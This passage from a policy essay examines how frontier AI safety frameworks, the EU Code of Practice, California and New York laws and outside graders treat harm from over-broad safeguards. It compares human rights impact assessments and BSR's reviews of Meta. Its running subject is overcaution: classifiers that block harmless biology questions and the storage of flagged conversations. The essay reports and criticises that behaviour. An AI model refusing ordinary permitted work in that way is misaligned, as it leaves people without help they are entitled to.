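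Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks around February 2025. Meta would not release a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Amazon would not deploy a model beyond a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards, and Microsoft would pause if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk. A developer can use conditions like these to tell when a safeguard is too weak, but not when it is too broad.

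### Is this the job of other documents?

The companies can reasonably argue that a framework for catastrophes is not meant to cover everything that can go wrong with a chatbot. Anthropic writes that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns, and that it wants to keep its framework focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. A longer list of duties might take attention away from those risks.

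There is also a case for leaving these harms out on purpose, because a safety team that considers only catastrophe is harder to pressure. Refusals annoy paying customers, so a company already has a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards. If the safety assessment also had to list every drawback of a classifier, executives who wanted to release a model early could quote the team's own report to argue for weaker protection.

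This defence works well for harms unrelated to safeguards against catastrophe, such as biased answers about job applicants. Another team can deal with those without changing the biology classifier. But only the people who set that classifier's rules and threshold can reduce its over-refusal, so for that harm the defence depends on whether another document governs what they do.

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, both treat needless refusals as a real downside and urge the model to help where it reasonably can. But they are mainly addressed to the model, so they don't help users when a separate classifier intercepts their questions.

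The constitution does constrain some staff. Anthropic plans to monitor internally for training methods and data that are inconsistent with the constitution, so someone who trained Claude to refuse all biology questions might have to explain why. The plan describes no such check on someone who used a classifier to block the same questions.

System cards come closer to the decision, since companies publish them with new models, but they record choices already made. They report over-refusal rates, but the figures for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 left out most of what the biology classifier did. Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards when it released Fable 5.1, and referred to some uncertainty in its judgement of the risk. Uncertainty is a sensible reason for caution, but choosing between a broad safeguard and a narrow one also requires comparing what each would block.

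Anthropic showed more concern for users in some of its older plans. In October 2024, it described a tiered access system that would "balance security concerns with the need for flexibility". Staff would consider how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its work would be. The planned classifiers would score an answer while the model was still writing it, to keep delays short. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding.

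Anthropic also says on its policy's web page that the governance of AI risk should be "proportional". In practice this has mostly meant stronger safeguards for more capable models. In February, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 had lighter protection than Opus 4.6, which had more knowledge of biology. A lawyer judging whether a restriction on someone's rights is proportionate would also consider how much it burdens the person and whether a milder measure would work nearly as well.

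The exact wording of a framework may affect a lab's decisions less than a close reading suggests. In the earlier post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi described flexibility as the policy's fundamental principle and expected the policy to have only some influence on Anthropic's decisions. After reading the August report, thezvi predicted that the leading developers would find a way around a threshold if a model crossed it harmlessly, and would act on an obvious danger even if no model had technically crossed a threshold. If so, a new clause about over-refusal would not force any lab to narrow a classifier.

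An employee who believes a classifier is weaker than the company promised can object by reporting a possible breach of its policy, anonymously if necessary, but one who believes the classifier blocks far too many scientists has no clear breach to report.

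## What laws and outside graders ask labs to report

Companies write their frameworks partly for regulators and outside critics. If neither group asks about over-refusal or lost privacy, a company has little reason to report them.

The European Union makes the most detailed demands. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show that they comply. In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments for these companies. The drafters say in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused.

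Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

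### What counts as a systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale. The effect can come from a model's wide reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the Code, companies must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They must also look for others, and the Code's examples include risks to privacy and to freedom of expression and information.

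Those examples could cover a safeguard, on a generous reading. A filter on a very popular model might keep millions of people from information they have a right to seek, and a rule that every conversation be stored might threaten their privacy. This harm can grow with a model's capabilities, as it did with Fable 5.

Under the Code, a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, but a clumsy filter can block harmless questions on a weak model too. The Code also calls for every commitment to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. A company that left over-refusal out of its assessment would therefore be unlikely to break the Code. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires very large online platforms to consider how their protective measures affect people's rights.

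### How the Code decides whether a risk is acceptable

For each risk, a company defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The company chooses how much risk it will accept, but it must do so in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this keeps the company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. The company also adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or attackers get around its safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds each systemic risk, and all of them together, acceptable.

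Benefits play no part in this decision, so their loss can't count against a safeguard, though it could, at least in principle, under Anthropic's own policy.

The company then explains its decision in a model report, which it sends to the AI Office.

| What the report must contain | What it would reveal about harm from safeguards |
|---|---|
| A detailed argument that the systemic risks are acceptable | Nothing |
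| The topics on which the model should refuse | What the company meant to block, but not what it blocks by mistake |
| A comparison of the risks with safeguards and with the model's abilities fully drawn out | How much the safeguards help, but not what they cost |
| The safeguards, how they meet the Code's requirements, and their limitations | Possibly something, if the company counts over-refusal as a limitation |
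| Available reports from outside evaluators | Only what the evaluators chose to study |

The Code's one example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot. This is a side effect of a safeguard, but it matters here because it makes the model less safe. A company could also report that its classifier blocks nine in ten harmless biology questions, but the Code doesn't require it to measure this.

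Elsewhere the Code does treat mistaken refusals as a problem. It requires that the teams testing a model have enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. It includes no equivalent protection for a patient who gets the same refusal.

Like Anthropic's policy, the Code makes a safeguard easier to widen than to narrow. If a deliberate change to a model seriously undermines the argument that its risks are acceptable, the company has to complete a full new assessment before releasing the change. Narrowing a classifier could trigger this requirement, but widening one rarely would, because it usually strengthens the argument.

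Safeguards can shut out the people who test them, and the Code does reduce this harm. Companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. They must not retaliate with lawsuits or technical measures against any of these evaluators who follow certain rules. This protection resembles the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues proposed. But companies select the evaluators by criteria they write themselves, so this protection would probably not help a researcher who tests a model from an ordinary account.

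### A principle about biomedical research

The Code mentions proportionality in its recitals, the opening principles that guide how people interpret the rest. Under the main recital on the subject, assessments, safeguards and the detail of the paperwork should all be proportionate to the risk. This mostly protects companies from needless work on minor risks.

Another recital, much closer to the problem with Fable 5, encourages developers to find targeted methods, such as "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that this takes more technical effort. The Code came out eleven months before Fable 5, and Anthropic's later work on the classifier was the kind of improvement the recital describes. But companies that sign the Code only "recognise" this principle, and no commitment requires them to measure how much biomedical help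 they have removed or to restore it by any date.

The Code requires "appropriate" safeguards, and defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A lawyer could argue that a broad classifier is not necessary if a narrow one would reduce the risk just as much. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives this argument some support, because it uses the general EU principle of proportionality to interpret another part of the Code, on who inside a company is responsible for risk.

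The argument would not help in harder cases. If the broad classifier stops slightly more attackers, a company can call it necessary for that extra protection, no matter how many biologists it blocks. The definition doesn't require anyone to compare the extra protection with the extra harm.

The commitment on responsibility also calls for staff to take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. The Code lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as one sign of this approach, but it lists no sign that would reveal excessive caution.

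The AI Office might learn of harm from a safeguard after the fact, because companies must report serious harm to a person's health if their model led to it, even indirectly. A refusal that kept someone from seeking urgent treatment might conceivably qualify, but the company would first have to hear about it. The Code tells companies investigating an incident to look for safeguards that failed or that someone got around, but it doesn't mention safeguards that blocked the wrong person.

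### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires less than the EU Code. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

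SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Wrongly blocked questions do a little harm to each of many people, so they would not meet this definition even if the total were large. A company's framework must describe how it reviews, before releasing a model, whether its safeguards are adequate, but need not address whether they are excessive. Transparency reports must state general restrictions on a model's use, which might include a ban on toxicology questions, but need not say how many toxicologists such a ban affects.

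The law may even discourage companies from promising to limit over-refusal. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies another reason to leave out promises they aren't required to make, such as a maximum false-positive rate.

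New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will similarly require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. These requirements start on January 1, 2027, under a deal Hochul made with legislators. The Act also focuses on severe harm from models, and does not require developers to report how much legitimate work their safeguards block.

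The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 might still go further. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Those standards could require companies to measure false positives, and the outside auditors the companies have agreed to hire could check the figures.

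### What the graders look for

Several organisations grade companies' frameworks or offer templates for them, and companies care about the grades because a bad one can hurt their reputation. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the most detailed grades. It scored twelve companies in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

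SaferAI wants companies to specify in advance how they will prevent theft and misuse of a model, and to set measurable targets for how effective those safeguards must be at each level of risk. Companies should then keep checking that the safeguards work, and pause if they can't meet the targets. A company could satisfy all of this with a classifier that blocks every question about biology, because it would be easy to specify and very effective.

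The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the safeguards and monitoring of eight companies in late 2025 for its AI Safety Index, using the EU Code's measures as a reference. It mostly criticized the companies' safeguards as vague. For example, it wrote that Anthropic described high-level outcomes without measurable protocols, and that xAI's safeguards did not correspond to its risk thresholds. It also noted that xAI used "narrow, topically-focused filters" against biological and chemical weapons. A narrow filter may block far fewer harmless questions, or it may miss attackers, but the comparison discusses neither possibility.

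METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies, based mainly on the EU Code and SB 53. METR does not recommend it as an ideal policy. A company that adopted it would release a model only after finding the risks acceptable, and would have to use "sufficient" safeguards. In an example from the August 2025 version, users must prove their identity before using a model's advanced cyberattack abilities. METR warns that the safeguards in its examples may not be enough for the risks they address, but does not warn that they may be more than the risks require.

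Under these criteria, a company could lose marks for a weak or vague safeguard but not for an excessive one.

### Which mistakes get noticed

A company that narrows a classifier may face an investigation, a fine and a worse grade if an attacker gets through. It faces none of these for keeping the classifier broad, and the people it blocks may never know what they lost. Regulators' attention adds to this difference in risk. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (November 2026) that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

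Customers push back against safeguards, as they did over Anthropic's 30-day storage rule. But this commercial pressure is weaker when a safeguard affects few people, such as toxicologists, or people who pay little, such as students. Companies are therefore most likely to keep excessive safeguards that affect these groups, and outside scrutiny would be most useful there.

The graders could fairly reply that weak protection is the bigger problem at present. In SaferAI's study of twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at only 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median for treating risks, which covers safeguards, was 21%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had identified before. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework for three of the eight companies it graded: DeepSeek,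 Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A grader with limited time has good reason to start with weak protection, since a catastrophe could be irreversible, unlike most blocked questions.

These scores are good evidence that companies have promised too little, but weaker evidence that the safeguards in use are too loose, because SaferAI graded what companies had written, not how well their safeguards worked. Six months later, the top scorer released Fable 5 with its broad biology block. A vague policy allows safeguards to be too loose or too strict, because it doesn't commit the company to stopping a given share of attacks or to letting a given share of harmless questions through.

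Graders might also worry that companies would use a criterion about excessive safeguards as an excuse to weaken good ones. They could reduce that risk by deducting marks only when a narrower safeguard would protect people about as well. They could also ask each company to publish its classifiers' false-positive rates by subject, without lowering marks for strong protection.

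## How human rights impact assessment treats harm from protective measures

Human rights assessors already look for harm caused by excessive safeguards. A human rights impact assessment is a study of how a company's activity affects people's rights, judged against international human rights standards. It covers everyone the activity affects, including people a classifier wrongly blocks and people an attacker might hurt.

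### The steps of an assessment

Most human rights impact assessments follow the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles apply to companies of every size. They aren't a treaty, and a company that ignores them breaks the law only where national law contains similar duties. Under the principles, a company should find out how it might harm people's rights, act on the findings, check whether its actions worked, and report on them.

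Under the United Nations guide to interpreting the principles, a company harms someone's rights when its action removes or reduces their ability to enjoy them. An AI safeguard can affect rights including privacy, health, freedom of expression (which covers seeking information) and a share in the benefits of scientific progress. It is debatable whether a single refusal harms these rights, because no company has to answer every question and the user may find the answer elsewhere. The case for harm is stronger when the alternatives are much worse, as they may be for a biologist who needs a frontier model, or when the company takes something from the user, such as the privacy of a conversation.

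Assessors begin by deciding which activity, people and rights to study, a step called scoping. Any internationally recognised right may be relevant. A company can include the assessment in its ordinary risk management, but only if it considers risks to people as well as to itself. It should start as early as possible and repeat the assessment before a product launch or a major policy change. By that standard, Anthropic should have assessed its biology classifier before launching Fable 5 in June and again before narrowing the block in August.

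The company then consults the people it might affect, directly if possible and in a language they understand. If it can't reach them, it can consult independent experts and human rights defenders. For a biology classifier, it would need to hear from virologists, students and patients as well as specialists in biological weapons. A chatbot company could ask people a short question just after it blocks them, although this would miss anyone who had already given up asking.

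Next, assessors work out how closely the company is connected to each harm. If its classifier blocks a patient's harmless question, the company caused the harm itself and should stop or prevent it. If a terrorist misuses its model, the company may have contributed to the harm, in which case it should end its own contribution and use whatever influence it has to reduce the rest. Frontier safety frameworks, by contrast, analyse misuse in detail and barely mention what safeguards block. A closer connection doesn't make a harm more severe, so a blocked question is still much less serious than an attack.

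The company has to give someone the job of acting on the findings, with enough authority and money to do it. It should track the results with figures and feedback from the people affected, and publish enough for outsiders to judge its response. People it has harmed should get a remedy, such as an apology, compensation or a return to their earlier position. For example, a user who wrongly lost an account would get it back. A complaints process also lets the company find harms that its assessors missed.

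### Rating severity

A company that can't deal with every harm at once should begin with the most severe. *Phase 3* (Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), part of a toolbox from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, gives three criteria for rating severity. Scale is how serious the harm is for the person, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediability is the extent to which they can't be restored to their earlier position. One of these can be enough to make a harm severe.

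Here is how an assessor might rate some harms that AI safeguards can cause. The ratings are illustrative, and a real assessor would settle them with the people concerned.

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Can the company put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student's harmless question is blocked | Usually low | Very large | Usually, by answering it |
| A patient puts off seeing a doctor after a refusal | Sometimes high | Unknown | Not always |
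| A virologist can't use the best model | Moderate | Small, but patients may lose later | Partly, through trusted access |
| A stored conversation leaks | High for some people | Potentially large | No, it can't become private again |
| Police visit a harmless user | High | Probably small | Only partly |

The same event can harm some people more than others. In one of the toolbox's examples, a company's use of land moves a village's water point from 200 metres to 2 kilometres away, which is hardest on people without vehicles. Similarly, a model's refusal matters more to a patient who has no doctor.

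Assessors also have to look at who is harmed. Suppose ten harms each affect five people out of 100. Each figure looks small, but if the same five people suffer all ten harms, the company may be discriminating against them. An average false-positive rate can hide the same pattern.

Small harms from several companies can also add up. Factories that each release a permitted amount of pollution may together ruin a river. If one AI company blocks virology, virologists can use another company's model, but if every leading company blocks it, virologists lose access to frontier models. A company that studied only its own classifier would not find that harm.

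Human rights impact assessment has no universal threshold for severe harm, because assessors rank the harms they find against one another. The ranking determines which harms a company deals with first, but the company must still deal with the rest, so it couldn't dismiss over-refusal just because a biological attack would be worse.

Ranking harms by severity works poorly for rare catastrophes. Götzmann and colleagues leave probability out of severity, though probability may help a company choose what to study and in what order to act. Under the United Nations guide, a low probability alone can't justify giving a severe harm less priority. This stops a company from ignoring people because the harm to them is unlikely. But Anthropic's estimates of the risk from novel biological weapons span a very wide range, and an attack would top the severity ranking whether the risk is at the low end or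 the high end. A company deciding how much legitimate biology to block needs to know which end is closer to the truth.

The method is also stricter than a cost-benefit test in that a company can't make up for harming people's rights in one area by doing good in another. According to the UN guide, there is no equivalent of a carbon offset. Götzmann and colleagues worry that companies would otherwise advertise the jobs they create to draw attention away from the harm they do. In a human rights assessment, the benefits Anthropic listed in its February Risk Report wouldn't cancel a harm to users' privacy, which the company would have to address separately.

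### When a restriction is justified

Sometimes a company can't fully respect one right without limiting another. The Guiding Principles don't explain how to resolve such conflicts, so assessors borrow a test from the law that binds states. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only by law, and only if this is necessary for certain aims, such as national security, public health or the rights of others. Lawyers usually divide the test into four parts:

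- **Legality:** a clear, public rule sets out the restriction.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction serves one of the accepted purposes.
- **Necessity:** a milder measure would not achieve the aim.
- **Proportionality:** the restriction costs no more than its aim justifies.

Human rights bodies apply much the same test to privacy. Companies can use it too, although the covenant doesn't bind them directly.

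BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on social responsibility, uses a version of this test in *Meta's Expansion of End-to-End Encryption* (2022). It adds that a restriction must not discriminate, and it asks how a company could preserve the purpose of a right it can't fully uphold.

Suppose an AI company keeps a conversation for two years whenever its classifiers flag it. The company would need different evidence at each step to justify this.

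| Step | What the company must show | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Users can find out what it stores, for how long and who may read it | A published rule, and a check that users understand it |
| Legitimate aim | Storage addresses a specific threat | Examples or a threat model of attacks that take months |
| Necessity | A shorter period or less data would not work as well | The age of the oldest record that each investigation needed, and trials of less intrusive methods |
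| Proportionality | The added protection justifies the added loss of privacy | The number of harmless conversations stored, who has read them, any leaks, and the seriousness of the attacks stopped |
| Non-discrimination | Mistaken flags don't fall mainly on certain groups | False-positive rates by language, subject and type of user |

In an invented example, the classifiers flag a million conversations a year, and 95% of them are harmless. Under the two-year rule, the company holds 1.9 million harmless conversations at any time. Its staff investigate 100 serious cases a year, and their records show that 99 of these needed no conversation older than six months. With a six-month rule, the company would hold 475,000. The last 18 months of storage therefore add about 1.4 million harmless conversations and help with one more case a year.

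The extra storage is hard to defend if that case usually involves spam, and easier to defend if it involves a biological weapon. But even then, the company could keep only weapons-flagged conversations for two years and delete the others after six months. That would protect people about as well and expose far fewer of them, so the broader rule would fail the necessity step.

The evidence is harder to gather for very rare attacks. If a plot that only old records could reveal happens about once every 20 years, two years of records have roughly a 10% chance of including one, so a company that found none couldn't conclude that long storage was useless. It would have to rely on threat models and expert judgement, which outsiders would have trouble checking. Even if the figures were perfect, the test has no rule for how many people's privacy one prevented attack is worth.

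### Moderation during the May 2021 violence

BSR's review of Meta's role in Israel and Palestine shows how an assessor can find harm from a safeguard even with poor data. In May 2021, after protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem, Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel carried out airstrikes on Gaza. Users complained that Meta was removing Palestinians' posts. That September, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended an independent review of whether Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew was biased.

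Meta hired BSR to do a quick review instead of a full impact assessment. BSR worked from September 2021 to April 2022 and published its findings in September 2022. It interviewed Meta staff and affected people, and examined internal data and individual removals. It looked for over-enforcement, where Meta removed posts or penalised accounts that had broken no rule, and under-enforcement, where it missed those that had.

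BSR found over-enforcement and under-enforcement in both Arabic and Hebrew. Over-enforcement was greater for Arabic, even after adjusting for the number of speakers, while under-enforcement appeared to be greater for Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the violence. BSR also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and that some posts may have gone to moderators who didn't understand it.

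A contractor's employee mistakenly added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. Searches for the hashtag then stopped showing posts, although people were using it widely to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

Each wrongful removal could also add a strike to the user's account, and strikes could make later posts harder to find. Users kept their strikes unless they appealed successfully. An appeals process alone was therefore a poor remedy, particularly for activists and journalists who needed an audience during the fighting.

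BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and freedom from discrimination. It found no evidence of intentional bias but did find unintentional bias, which it defined as seemingly neutral rules and systems that affect some people differently. For example, legal lists of terrorist organisations focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Meta's rules against praising listed groups made no exception for a group's role in government, so Palestinians faced limits on political speech about Hamas, which governed Gaza.

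BSR published no error rates because it considered the data too weak for formal disclosure. Nobody knew what share of posts in each language broke the rules, so the review couldn't establish how much should have been removed. BSR relied partly on information from Meta and cautioned that its work was not an audit. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), human rights groups welcomed the report but called Meta's censorship of Palestinians "constant and deliberate". The groups agreed with BSR that there was harm but disagreed about intent, which an assessor can't easily judge from interviews and data supplied by the company.

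BSR's review made 21 recommendations. Several would help Meta reduce both over- and under-enforcement, such as sending Arabic posts to people who know the dialect, finishing a Hebrew classifier, and making penalties proportionate to violations. BSR also wanted a system for measuring both problems during a crisis. In 2022 Meta agreed to carry out ten recommendations, partly carry out four and study six. Lawfare reported that Meta rejected the proposal to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social media, and said it would rely on its own lawyers.

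In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Meta had already been doing four of these before the review and completed the other 12 afterwards. The 16 also include some recommendations that Meta had promised to carry out only in part. Of the other five, one was still in progress, and Meta had decided to take no further action on four.

The biggest relevant change came in November 2024, three and a half years after the violence, when Meta launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expected the system to reduce errors but gave no error rate from before or after the launch. It gave up on extending detailed explanations of account strikes to the few areas that still lacked them, because other work had higher priority. It also dropped a plan to track hate speech by the group it targets,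 citing limited resources.

So the harm was mentioned, it was partly measured in private, and it changed some decisions. Meta could still abandon what it didn't want to pay for, and it said that publishing the update didn't mean it agreed with any of BSR's findings. Meta (2025) also says it is the only company to have disclosed an outside human rights review about Israel and Palestine. Companies that publish nothing avoid this kind of scrutiny, so they have little incentive to follow Meta.

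### Encryption and child safety

BSR's other assessment for Meta, published in April 2022, examined end-to-end encryption, a measure that protects privacy but makes some abuse harder to detect. The encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. Meta already used end-to-end encryption in WhatsApp and planned to extend it to Messenger and Instagram's direct messages. Child protection groups feared that Meta would no longer be able to find people sharing images of child sexual abuse.

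BSR worked on the assessment from October 2019 to September 2021, while Meta was still making decisions about the change. BSR couldn't consult a representative sample of Meta's 2.8 billion users, so it interviewed specialists in areas such as privacy, child protection and counterterrorism. Outside experts and Meta reviewed the draft.

The severity criteria were less useful with so many users, because almost every harm could affect a very large number of people and its seriousness varied from case to case. BSR also saw little value in estimating likelihood, because criminals were certain to exploit encrypted messages. It called any attempt to decide whether encryption was good or bad on balance "inherently flawed", because encryption's effects on different rights are connected. For instance, encryption that hides a criminal from the police can also hide a victim's messages from a criminal.

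BSR applied its test for restrictions in both directions. It first considered limiting everyone's privacy to protect children, either by not extending encryption or by scanning messages for known abuse images. The aim was plainly legitimate, but BSR judged that giving up encryption was neither necessary nor proportionate, because Meta could look for suspicious behaviour, make it easier to report abuse, and stop adults from contacting children they didn't know.

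BSR then considered encrypting messages without any scanning. Leaving out scanning would be hard to justify if Meta could detect abuse images without weakening the encryption. In theory, homomorphic encryption could make this possible, because it lets a computer process data while it stays encrypted. But in Meta's research, one version took about 20 million seconds per message, or more than seven months. BSR concluded that Meta should extend encryption, rely on other ways to protect children, and keep studying the technology.

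BSR's reasoning about necessity is open to question. It accepted that only detection and blocking could fully prevent people from sharing abuse images, so its alternatives could not achieve the whole aim, and scanning might pass a strict necessity test for that purpose. BSR's stronger argument is that removing encryption would place too great a burden on everyone else. This is a judgement about proportionality, which a child protection group could reasonably dispute.

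The assessment also considered that if Meta showed it could scan encrypted messages for abuse images, governments might require it to search for criticism of the government too. BSR thought this risk could justify refusing to scan even if the technology worked. AI companies that store conversations to catch attackers face a similar problem, since a government could demand the records for another purpose.

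Meta (2022) agreed to carry out 34 of BSR's 45 recommendations, partly carry out four and study six, and rejected one. It had already made reporting abuse easier, and said that reports had grown by nearly 50% in a year. That increase doesn't show whether children were safer, because people may have been reporting a larger share of the abuse or there may have been more of it. BSR had also recommended work on quantifying harms.

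Meta considered end-to-end encryption incompatible with any scanning that revealed a message's content without users' consent and control, while BSR wanted to keep the possibility of such scanning open. In a later summary, BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of Meta's Expansion of End-to-End Encryption* called both positions defensible on human rights grounds. This suggests that the test is more useful for ruling out poorly justified policies than for deciding between well-justified ones.

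Meta later reversed part of the plan. It encrypted Messenger in 2023 but made encryption optional on Instagram, then removed the option on May 8, 2026. Meta can now read Instagram messages, including photos and voice notes (Help Net Security, *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*). The company said few people had used the feature. Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, objected that low use was to be expected because users had to switch encryption on themselves and it was available only in some regions. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that Meta had promised to encrypt messages by default.

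The British child protection charity NSPCC welcomed the removal because encryption can help abusers avoid detection, Dawn reported. Meta could have made a human rights argument for its decision on those grounds, but it cited low use instead. The Guiding Principles call for a new assessment before a change this large. Meta doesn't appear to have published one, and the 2022 assessment gave users no way to hold Meta to its original plan.

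### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act makes part of this voluntary practice mandatory for very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Under Article 34, they must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including harm to fundamental rights such as privacy, freedom of expression and non-discrimination. They must also consider how their own moderation systems affect these risks.

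Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to respond to the risks they identify with safeguards that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, "with particular consideration to the impacts of such measures on fundamental rights". A platform that adopted a broad filter against terrorist posts would have to consider the journalists it might silence. Platforms that break the Act can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The EU's Code of Practice for AI models contains no equally direct instruction to consider the effects of safeguards on rights.

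Both articles initially leave the balance to the platform. They set no maximum error rate, and a company could describe the effect on free expression in a paragraph and keep the filter as it was. Other parts of the Act require platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong, and the largest platforms must break these down by the EU's official languages. Arabic isn't one of those languages, so this duty wouldn't have produced the comparison BSR needed.

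The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit each year and publish the results with their risk assessments. The first reports came out in late 2024. They typically rated each risk, described the platform's safeguards, and rated the remaining risk. Civil society groups that reviewed the reports in 2025 complained that they contained too little data to judge whether the safeguards worked, and little evidence that platforms had consulted the people affected. Without evidence of how well a safeguard works, readers can't tell whether its benefits justify the speech it suppresses.

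Regulators have acted on some of the harm from moderation. In October 2025, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their side or submit evidence when they appealed. Users who can't do either have little chance of showing that a harmless post was removed by mistake. But the Commission was enforcing the Digital Services Act's specific rules on appeals, and it is easier to check whether a platform followed those than whether it struck the right balance under Article 35.

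The Act doesn't automatically cover AI chatbots. Its duties on very large services are written for platforms and search engines, and they begin only after the Commission designates a service. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold for designation. Even if the duties apply to that feature, they may not cover a biology classifier on a model that businesses use through an API.

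### Assessments of AI companies

Human rights assessors have been adapting their methods to software for several years. The Danish Institute's *Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities* explains that older guidance dealt largely with mines, factories and other physical sites. In *Phase 3* of the institute's guidance, Kernell and Veiberg (2020) adapted its general toolbox to digital products and services.

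Assessors have also studied a safeguard in its own right. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) examined a scheme through which technology companies share signs of child sexual exploitation, so that someone banned from one service can't simply move to another. The scheme protects children, but a mistaken report could harm an innocent person at several companies. AI companies would face the same problem if they shared lists of users suspected of working on weapons.

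No frontier lab appears to have published a full human rights impact assessment of a generative AI model or its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about their models' dangers, but these don't follow the steps of such an assessment, which include consulting affected people, rating the severity of harm to their rights and offering a remedy. Meta has published such assessments of its social media and messaging services. Companies may have done similar work on AI privately, but affected people can't challenge unpublished findings.

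BSR could compare Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew because Meta gave it internal data and individual cases. With similar access to a lab, an outside assessor could compare a biology classifier's false positives across languages and professions, and interview people in the groups it blocks most often. The lab's current reports lack this kind of evidence. The lab would still choose the assessor, set the scope and decide which recommendations to follow, as Meta did.

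Speed would also be a problem. BSR's review of the May 2021 violence was meant to be quick, but it took about seven months to complete and another five to publish. The encryption assessment took nearly two years. Anthropic's broad biology block lasted about eight weeks in its own apps, so a review on either timetable would have described a classifier that no longer existed. To influence a decision about such a block, assessors would have to start before the model's release and publish partial findings within weeks.

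## How drug regulators weigh side effects against benefits

Drug regulators must count side effects when they decide whether a product can go on sale. US law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug only if it is safe and effective. Because any drug can do harm, the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, according to its *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). A company that applies for approval must summarise both and explain why the benefits are greater. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the whole European Union. Regulators there must refuse a drug whose balance of benefit and risk is unfavourable, according to EMA's *Report of the CHMP working group on benefit-risk assessment models and methods*.

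### Recording side effects in a trial

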